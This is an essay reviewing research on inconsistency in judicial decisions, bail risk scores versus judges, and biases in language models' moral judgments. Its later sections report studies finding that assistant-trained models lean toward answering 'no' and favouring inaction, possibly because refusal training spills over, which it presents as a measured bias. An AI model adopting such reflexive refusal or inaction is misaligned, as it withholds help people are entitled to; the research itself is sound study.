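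American immigration judges can differ widely in how often they grant asylum. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined about 140,000 of their decisions. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. These two judges are extremes from a large court, so the typical gap is smaller, but differences in the applicants' stories could hardly explain a gap of 83 points.

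An asylum judge may also be influenced by her own previous ruling. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they had granted it in the case before. The pattern was stronger after a run of similar rulings. A judge who has granted several cases may feel that a refusal is due, as a gambler may feel that black is due after four reds. Few judges would accept the previous applicant's success as a reason to refuse the next one, though the effect is modest compared with the differences between judges.

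Law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski and magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have used invented cases to test how judges decide. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), written with Chris Guthrie, they asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much to award a man who had lost the use of his legs when a truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some judges first had to rule on a claim that his damages were less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while those who had not seen the claim awarded $1,249,000. The claim was absurd, but the $75,000 figure seems to have lowered their awards. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and it has replicated well in other groups.

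The evidence on race is more mixed. In 2009 Rachlinski, Wistrich and two colleagues tested 133 trial judges and found that many of the white judges linked good words with white faces more readily than with Black faces. When the experimenters flashed words associated with Black Americans too quickly for the judges to notice, the judges who made this link most strongly tended to be harsher on defendants whose race the file did not mention. But when a file stated the defendant's race, white judges treated Black and white defendants alike, though they may have guessed the experiment's purpose and been careful. Many experiments that use flashed words have since failed to replicate, so that result is less certain.

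### The hungry judges

The best-known study of judges' inconsistency is also one of the least secure. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges took two food breaks a day. At the start of each session, they ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Many readers concluded that judges were denying parole because they were hungry.

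That would follow only if the prisoners at the end of a session were similar to those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the prisoners differed. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

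The psychologist Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed that time management could also produce much of the drop. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals. A judge with five minutes left before lunch might postpone a case that she can tell will take ten, but still fit in a quick refusal. The last ruling before lunch would then nearly always be a refusal. Glöckner simulated judges who planned in this way and whose standards never changed, and their favourable rulings also fell sharply towards the end of a session. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of hunger or fatigue, though a smaller effect remains possible.

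The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. Another psychologist, Daniël Lakens, calculated in 2017 that it amounted to about *d* = 2, which is roughly nine times the corrected effect of wording in moral experiments. He argued that if hunger affected people's minds that strongly, we would see its effects everywhere just before lunch. The case for machines is stronger without this study. Judges may well decide worse when they are tired, but these rulings don't show how much worse.

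### When judges disagree about values

Two judges can agree on every fact about a defendant and still rule differently because they disagree about which mistake is worse, so not all variation between judges is error.

Suppose that a judge must either detain a defendant before trial or release him, and that he has a probability *p* of committing a crime if released. Let *R* be how bad she thinks it is to release someone who goes on to commit a crime, and *D* how bad she thinks it is to detain someone who would have been harmless. By her own values, she should detain him if

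*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *R*)

A judge who thinks wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. A judge who thinks wrongful release four times as bad should detain anyone above 20%. If a defendant's risk is 35%, the first judge will release him and the second will detain him, though neither has misjudged the risk or been inconsistent. More training in statistics would not make them agree, and a machine could replace them both only if somebody chose how heavily it should weigh each mistake (*D* and *R*).

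The defendant can still complain that his freedom depended on which judge he got. The complaint is even stronger in asylum cases, because the law sets a single standard for every judge, a well-founded fear of persecution. Differences in values may explain much of the gap in Miami without making it fair.

Court records can help show whether judges differ in values or in skill. Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 commit a crime, and the severe judge releases 60, of whom 12 do, so the rate is 20% for both. If the severe judge merely had a lower threshold for detention, he would have detained the riskier defendants, and the rate among those he released would have been lower. It wasn't, so he seems to be worse at telling who is dangerous. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, and he may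 have detained some low-risk people for those reasons.

Supporters of machine advice can avoid part of this problem by measuring people against the principles they already hold. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that we often fall short of our own principles. They cite research in which people committed to equality still had racist intuitions that distorted their judgments. They also call it inconsistent that governments imposed military quarantines for plague in the 1990s but not for HIV or malaria, which killed more people. This example is weaker because mosquitoes spread malaria, so confining patients would do much less to stop it, and a government could treat plague and malaria differently on principle.

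The results on wording and order are harder to explain away, because most people seem to expect a moral view to last unless there is a reason to change it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which people regarded leaders who abandoned a moral position as hypocritical and unworthy of support. Yet many participants reversed their own moral views within a week without such a reason.

None of these studies tested a machine, so they don't show that any existing one would do better.

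## Do statistical risk scores decide better than judges?

Bail hearings provide the best evidence on whether a machine would decide better than a person. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing another crime. Researchers can check that prediction later, whereas they can't check who deserved a kidney. A well-built formula does much better than judges in simulations, but a simpler formula did worse than the judge in the first randomised trial.

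### What a judge sees and a formula does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparison with a few symbols. *Y* is what the defendant will do, such as failing to appear in court. *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as his age, his charges and his criminal history. *U* stands for unrecorded considerations, which might include a sister in the courtroom who promises to drive him to the hearing. The Greek letter *ε* stands for irrelevant cues, such as the judge's own tiredness. Then

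machine's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

where *f* and *g* are the ways in which the machine and the judge turn information into a prediction.

The judge has more information than the machine, but she can still predict worse. She may weigh the recorded facts wrongly, or *ε* may reduce her accuracy more than *U* improves it. Anyone who defends judges on the grounds that they know things a machine doesn't therefore also needs to show that they use this knowledge well.

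The formulas that courts use are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known American risk score, uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. Its developers seem to have estimated the weights with a standard statistical method and then rounded them to simplify scoring. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found that if you pick one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't, the tool will give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

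### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

Researchers see how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose two men have identical files, but one tells the judge that he won't return for his trial. She jails him and releases the other, who turns up. A researcher with only the files might conclude that the jailed man would have turned up too.

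The other obstacle is that a judge's decision depends on more than her prediction. She might release a mother whom she expects to miss court, because the children would otherwise go into care. If the mother does miss court, the judge was not wrong about the risk. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because their calculations leave out something the judge cares about.

### A simulation with New York defendants

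Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with both obstacles in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail cases from New York City. The omitted payoff problem is smaller there because the judges have a narrow task. Judges decide based on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, according to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*.

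To address the selective labels problem, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of his 100. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of defendants should be similar. The formula then picks out the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. Removing them leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and there are records of how all 80 behaved after release. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court but only 9 of the other 80 did, the formula has done better than the strict judge.

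The formula benefits in this example from the lenient judge's earlier decision to detain 10 people, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the files. The method also can't show what would happen if the formula released someone whom even the most lenient judges would jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much riskier they were than released defendants with similar records.

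The formula combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. In one simulation, using it to decide whom to detain could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

These figures come from a simulation using 2018 methods, and no court had let the formula make its decisions. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though Kleinberg and colleagues report reductions in every category, including violent crime. Newer methods might not do much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning helps most with rich data such as text or images, while a bail file has only a few facts.

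The comparison also showed that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, whom they tended to release if the current charge was minor. When the charge was serious, they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous. Measured against the correct answer, this pattern is a bias.

The judges also seem to have been noisy. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what the defendants would do, and following this model's predictions reduced crime more than following the judges. The model presumably learned the judges' usual weights, including the bad ones, but not their variation from one day to the next. It also had no access to the unrecorded considerations, *U*, which should have made it worse than the judges if they had been using those considerations well overall.

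Kleinberg and colleagues say that a court could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated the average risk of misconduct for white and Black defendants in New York City. They concluded that two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions, which leaves only about a third explained by differences in risk. A smaller gap in release rates would not make the formula fair by every measure, because fairness measures conflict.

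### Could the judges have had good reasons?

The judges may have been pursuing aims that the researchers failed to measure. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. Roughly, it looks for a judge who detains people with one kind of record but releases riskier people with another. Nobody knows exactly how the detained group would have behaved if released, so the test assumes the highest risk that the data allow for them, which is the assumption most generous to the judge. If the detained group still looks safer than the released group, no consistent trade-off between wrongful detention and wrongful release can explain the judge's decisions.

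Rambachan applied the test to the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The others may have made such mistakes too. Still, the estimate is weaker evidence against the judges than the headline figures from the simulation might suggest.

Rambachan also found that results improved when a formula replaced the judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes. When it replaced all of their decisions, whether the results were better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

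### The judges who beat the algorithm

Courts that use a risk score normally let the judge override it, in the hope that she will notice something the score missed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this hope in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a pretrial score earlier than most of the United States.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how many would have got into trouble if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient, but ranks defendants by risk as it does, will do exactly as well. She will do better or worse only if she disagrees about who is risky.

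On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in age, other demographics, political affiliation and years on the bench, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The sample had only 62 judges, so this group was about six people, too few to conclude much from their backgrounds.

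The two groups seem to differ in their use of *U*. Both overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges did better than the model of them, so they were probably adding something useful that was not in the data. The other judges did worse than the model of them, as the New York judges had.

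The less successful judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a lot. They also overreacted to cases in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. After hearing one, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which didn't detectably reduce misconduct.

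When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about how they set monetary bail, the less successful ones said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones said they cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. These are self-reports, but they fit the pattern in the court records. A person handling the case can have important information that a formula lacks, though few judges in this city used it well.

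### A randomised trial

All of this evidence relies on reconstructing what would have happened if judges had decided differently. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) instead reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge could either demand cash bail or release the arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

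Randomising gets around part of the selective labels problem. Let *h* be the share of arrestees who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since chance formed the two groups, *h* should be about the same in both. The share of arrestees who faced cash bail needlessly is

*h* − (share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble)

Suppose 60 arrestees in every 100 got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble when the judge saw the recommendation, compared with 58 when the judge did not see it. Then the recommendation prevented two needless demands for bail per 100 cases. We don't need to know *h*, because it cancels out when we subtract one group's figure from the other's.

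The real recommendations made little difference. The judge's decisions matched them in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in about 75% when the judge had. (The 70% is therefore a rate of agreement without the score, not the rate at which judges followed it, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report.) The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. Errors did not fall significantly for any of the three outcomes: missing court, a new crime and a new violent crime.

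Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. This is harder because the PSA didn't make the decisions in any group. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, nobody knows how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. But fewer than one in ten cases were like this, so the researchers could calculate useful upper and lower limits on the PSA's performance. The PSA would have required cash bail needlessly much more often than the judge did, and it would have made significantly more errors overall about violent crime. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

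The researchers describe the data as interim and the results as an illustration of their method. The language model is also at least two years old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

### How both results can be right

The New York simulation and the Wisconsin trial tested different algorithms on different outcomes, which could explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues built a flexible model to predict mainly who would miss court. The PSA adds up nine factors with rounded weights, and its errors in the trial were most noticeable for violent crime. Only 5% of the arrestees were recorded as committing a new violent crime, but the PSA recommended cash bail for more than a third. Most of those recommendations would count as errors in predicting violent crime, however well the PSA ranked people by risk.

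A more important difference, I think, is not in the algorithms at all.

The New York simulation compared how well judges and an algorithm chose whom to jail, with the number of people in jail held fixed. The trial compared the judge's decisions with recommendations that were harsher, because officials had built a certain tolerance for risk into them. Scores that rank defendants well by risk can still do worse than a judge in such a comparison if the threshold is set in the wrong place.

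Suppose that 20 of 100 arrestees would miss court. This table compares a judge with a score that ranks people better than she does:

| | Demands for bail | People who would miss court among them | Needless demands | Missed risks | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 7 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Score, harsh threshold | 36 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Score, judge's bail rate | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

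The score makes one more error than the judge with the harsh threshold, but six fewer at her bail rate. The numbers are invented, and the PSA might not have improved like this. The example shows only that a machine's recommendation can fail because of a policy choice people made, even when its predictions are good.

In this example, someone who thought a missed risk was twice as bad as a needless demand would prefer the score even with the harsh threshold, because its weighted errors total 40 points, compared with 44 for the judges.

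Whether a formula helps also depends on the judge, because one that would improve on an average judge's decisions could easily make a very good judge's decisions worse. In the mid-Atlantic city, one judge in ten beat the algorithm, and the Wisconsin trial may have involved a judge who was equally good.

### When a judge can ignore the advice

An accurate risk score helps only if the judge uses it well. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants, who were not judges, to predict how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. Participants who always saw an algorithm's estimate predicted better than those who never did, but still worse than the algorithm alone.

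Another group saw the estimate only when a second program predicted that it would improve their own guess. They did better overall than the people who always saw it, and about as well as the algorithm. They wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless defendants (23%, compared with 38% for those who always saw the estimate) but missed more of the people who broke the terms (51%, compared with 42%). A court that cared mostly about missed risks might not consider this an improvement.

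Advice can also affect a judge's decision without telling her anything new about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks when she makes a decision. She may be blamed less for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the official advice was to release him.

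The evidence on sentencing is thinner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from the score's advice, and when they did, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the advice would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Their estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

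### Predicting what someone will do and deciding what he is owed

Researchers study bail because it depends more on prediction than most moral decisions do. But even a perfect forecast would not settle a bail case. The defendant has not been convicted of the charge, so someone must still decide how much risk the public should accept to avoid jailing a person who may be innocent.

Sentencing is less a matter of prediction, because a sentence is also supposed to reflect what the offender did. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old man commit a burglary together, the younger man may well get a higher risk score, since young people tend to reoffend more. Many people would also say that his youth makes him less to blame. His age would then support a longer sentence on grounds of risk but a shorter one on grounds of blame. Even with a more accurate formula, the judge would have to decide which should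 matter more.

Judges can also respond to the same forecast in different ways. Angelova and colleagues found that the successful judges were much more likely to order treatment for drug use or counselling for mental health problems, while the others relied more on money bail. Two judges could agree that a man has a 40% chance of missing his hearing because he has no car and works nights. One might jail him for three weeks, and the other might move the hearing to the afternoon and arrange a lift.

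## Are language models less biased than people on moral questions?

A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so researchers have to test it to find out whether it reacts to irrelevant details. The results so far are mixed. Language models have been more swayed than ordinary people by how a question is worded, and more biased toward inaction. In simulated court cases, they have followed the law more closely than judges did and been little affected by sympathy, which is an advantage only if sympathy should not count.

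### A preference for doing nothing

The most direct comparison with people is by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models, which had to imitate a person's decision or advise on it. Some were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the greater good. In the others, cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule.

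In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. This may not mean much, since a model gives up nothing when it recommends a sacrifice. In the other dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people and usually endorsed inaction.

A second study, with a sample of 490 people according to its preprint, found that language models were also biased toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Someone who would help should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both.

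Asking both questions separates a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether to leave the meeting to help, and "no" 50% of the time when asked whether to stay. The average rate of choosing to help, 35%, shows how far the model leans towards inaction. The gap of 30 percentage points shows its preference for "no", because the choice was the same in both questions.

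404 Media reports that in the study this gap was 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). Cheung and colleagues note that GPT-4o was an exception to the tendency to answer "no".

A 30-point gap would matter a great deal in an adviser. The adviser might answer "no" when a woman asks whether to keep her father on a ventilator, and also answer "no" when her brother asks whether to take their father off it.

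PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The base version had been trained only to continue text, another had been trained further to act as an assistant, and a third, called Centaur, had been trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The comparison suggested that the assistant training was the likely source. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, which may also make them more likely to answer "no" to questions where "no" is not the cautious answer. That explanation is a guess, and results from one family of models are weak evidence.

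### The injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of omission bias. In one case, a driver has hit a deer, which lies on the road in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver to decide, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

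| First version: have the friend kill it? | Second version: stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | It suffers in the first and dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies in the first and suffers in the second | Action bias |

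Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an older collection and had a language model rewrite them in pairs like this. They then had another model answer each pair as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

Across eight models, the share of pairs that showed omission bias ranged from 0.063 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.550 for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. The rate was 0.491 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.110 for the one with 70 billion. The smaller and larger Gemma models had rates of 0.550 and 0.298, and the Qwen models had rates of 0.274 and 0.165.

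A low rate of omission bias can be misleading on its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of the eight models, but it answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, so it was consistent only 71% of the time. The larger Llama was consistent 84% of the time.

The researchers also tested four prompts that might reduce the bias. Telling the models to think step by step cut the average rate from 0.300 to 0.140, and telling them to state a general moral principle and then apply it cut the rate to 0.207. The second prompt looks weaker mainly because of the smallest Llama, whose rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896. Without that model, both prompts cut the average from about 0.27 to about 0.11. Some of this improvement is illusory, because the share of pairs with two "yes" answers also rose, from 0.062 to 0.143 with the step-by-step prompt and to 0.111 with the principle prompt.

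The other two prompts made things worse. The rate rose to 0.404 when the models were told to give a first answer and then argue against it, and to 0.567 when they were told to imagine the reversed version of the case before their final answer. The second result is surprising, since one might advise a person to do the same. Both prompts asked for a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the models then produced reasons to stick with inaction.

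No people took this test, so we can't say whether a rate of 0.30 is better or worse than the human rate. Selecting contested cases also raised the rate, which averaged about 0.17 on a random sample of all the rewritten dilemmas. In both versions of every case, "no" means inaction, so a model that leans towards the word "no", as most of the models in the earlier study did, would look as if it had an omission bias.

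The eight models are fairly old. Lee and colleagues added five others, which are not among the newest models either. Their rates ranged from 0.060 for GPT-4o to 0.252 for GLM-4.6, with Grok 4.3 at 0.119 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.179.

### Can it be right to answer "no" both times?

Someone who thinks that intervening is wrong in itself could answer "no" to both questions about the deer without any confusion. Let *V* be how much better it would be for the deer to die than to go on suffering, with a negative number if it would be worse. Let *c* be how bad it is to intervene at all, whatever the result. This person will say "no" to having the friend kill the deer if *V* < *c*, and "no" to stopping the friend if −*V* < *c*. Both are true when

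−*c* < *V* < *c*

If *c* is 3 and *V* is 2, this person will think it right to leave things alone in both versions. If *V* is 5, the deer's suffering outweighs the objection to intervening, so the person will have the friend kill the deer in the first version and won't stop the friend in the second. We should therefore expect a consistent person to answer "no" twice when the outcomes are closely balanced, and Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree.

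So the test cannot show that any single pair of "no" answers is a mistake. Lee and colleagues say something similar when they note that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally superior.

But the objection needs a rather unusual principle. Most people who would refuse to have the deer killed probably object to killing it, which is a reason to stop the friend. Only an objection to interfering as such supports "no" both times. That principle is hard to apply to another of the paper's examples, in which a model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging the same operation if it is not. A doctor is responsible for the patient in both cases, and that includes deciding whether the operation should be on the schedule.

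There is also some evidence that the models weren't following a principle that intervening is wrong. Anyone who believed that would presumably still believe it after thinking about the case. Lee and colleagues looked at 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice and then answered again after thinking step by step. The model kept both "no" answers in only 174 of them, about a third. In 270 it switched to consistently preferring one outcome, and in 73 it switched to "yes" both times.

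The principle also doesn't explain the gap between the answers to "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" Both versions describe the same action in different words, so a person who was against intervening would say "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying.

### Labels, positions and newer models

The format of the answer options can affect a model's response as much as the wording of the case. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work that had compared the moral preferences of language models with those of people. They found that changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' responses, and concluded that the earlier findings about the models' preferences did not hold.

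People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models for the same tendency. The models tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models were already a generation old at the time.

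*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) covers ten much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6, and about 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas. Huang points out that an answer to a yes–no question combines the word "yes" or "no", a position (first or second option) and a verdict on what the question proposes. If the answer changes when the question is reversed, any of the three could be responsible.

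To separate the word from the position, Huang asked both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, and printed the options in both orders. For each order, let *d* be the chance that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, minus the chance when "no" does. A model that ignores the wording has a *d* of zero. Then

pull of the word = ½ (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first)

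pull of the position = ½ (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first)

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a *d* of −0.91 when "yes" came first, close to the worst possible score of −1. It endorsed actions far more often when endorsing them meant answering "no". A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the score and a bias toward the second option for −0.21, although some of the model's answers were unusable.

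Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and swapped the labels and their order so that neither could favour one side. Some models still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if they approved and opposing when asked if they opposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the strongest such tendency, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Its *d* on the ordinary yes–no questions was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so a test using only those questions would have found almost no bias.

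Reasoning before answering reduced bias more in some models than in others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's *d* towards zero by 0.70 and Opus 5's by 0.28, and at Opus 5's highest reasoning setting, all its biases were small. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Neither a model's age nor its size predicted how biased it was.

The choice of dilemmas also affects how biased a model appears. Huang describes the chance that a model endorses an action as

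*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*))

where θ is how strongly the model favours the action on a rating scale, *m* is the push from the form of the question (added for one form and subtracted for the other), and *s* is how hesitant the model is. Take a model with *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. If it is evenly torn (θ = 0), it will endorse the action 82% of the time under one form and 18% under the other. If it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.9), the two figures are nearly 100% and 95%. A test made up of easy cases would find almost nothing wrong with this model, and the hard cases are the ones on which people most want advice.

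People can let a model answer a moral question in its own words instead of asking for a bare "yes" or "no". When Huang did this and had other models classify the answers, the models chose a side in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Their decisions agreed well with the rating scale (a typical correlation was 0.87). People who ask for advice this way may therefore get an answer closer to the model's settled view than these experiments suggest. That view can still favour inaction, which Huang's main analysis does not measure. The analysis also does not compare the models' biases with people's, so it does not show whether wording still affects the newest models more than it affects people.

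### Who the dilemma is about

Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models for prejudice, using dilemmas about people who differed in protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that are covered by discrimination law. Across 50,400 trials in four scenarios, some about protecting people and some about harming them, every model showed significant biases. The groups they favoured depended on the model and the scenario. Open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups.

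If a model has to choose which of two people to save, and they differ only in race, a regular preference for one race is a bias by the test of invariance. Tossing a coin would be less biased. Such a preference doesn't show that the models would discriminate as much in ordinary cases, because a slight preference can settle every choice between otherwise identical people and yet make no difference when one of them needs help more urgently. The result does undermine the idea that a computer is free of favouritism unless a programmer deliberately adds it.

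### Judges and models on the same cases

The models have done better in legal experiments. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The facts came from a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

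Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but failed.

Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on choice of law. In the case they were given, a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving him a lift, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how much sympathy the parties deserved, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might be to use the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might be to use the law of the state most closely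 connected with the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% for the judges.

That is a large difference, but a standard is meant to leave room for judgement, so some of the judges' "errors" under it may have been defensible. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also made mistakes under the rule, and their results under the rule and the standard were not statistically significantly different, according to a passage from the paper that readers quoted on Hacker News.

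The models also vary less from one answer to the next. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's.

Different models can still disagree with each other, even if each one is less noisy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised someone who could make more money by breaking a contract and fully compensating the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. That 96-point gap is larger than the gap between the two most extreme asylum judges in Miami. If all courts used one model, they would remove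 this variation, but they would also adopt that model's standard for when a promise is binding.

### Is sympathy a bias or a reason?

Under the law, a defendant's likeability shouldn't affect an appeal about a point of law. By that standard, the federal judges in the war crimes experiment were biased and GPT-4o was not. Posner and Saran ask whether this makes the model a better or worse judge, and say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

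They lean towards the view that GPT is a worse judge than professionals. In a passage quoted by Norton, a United States bankruptcy judge, they reason that GPT decided almost exactly as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT must be the worse judge. This doesn't follow, because students could be less experienced than professionals and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. Their stronger argument is that a judge who can depart from a rule can sometimes prevent a bad outcome.

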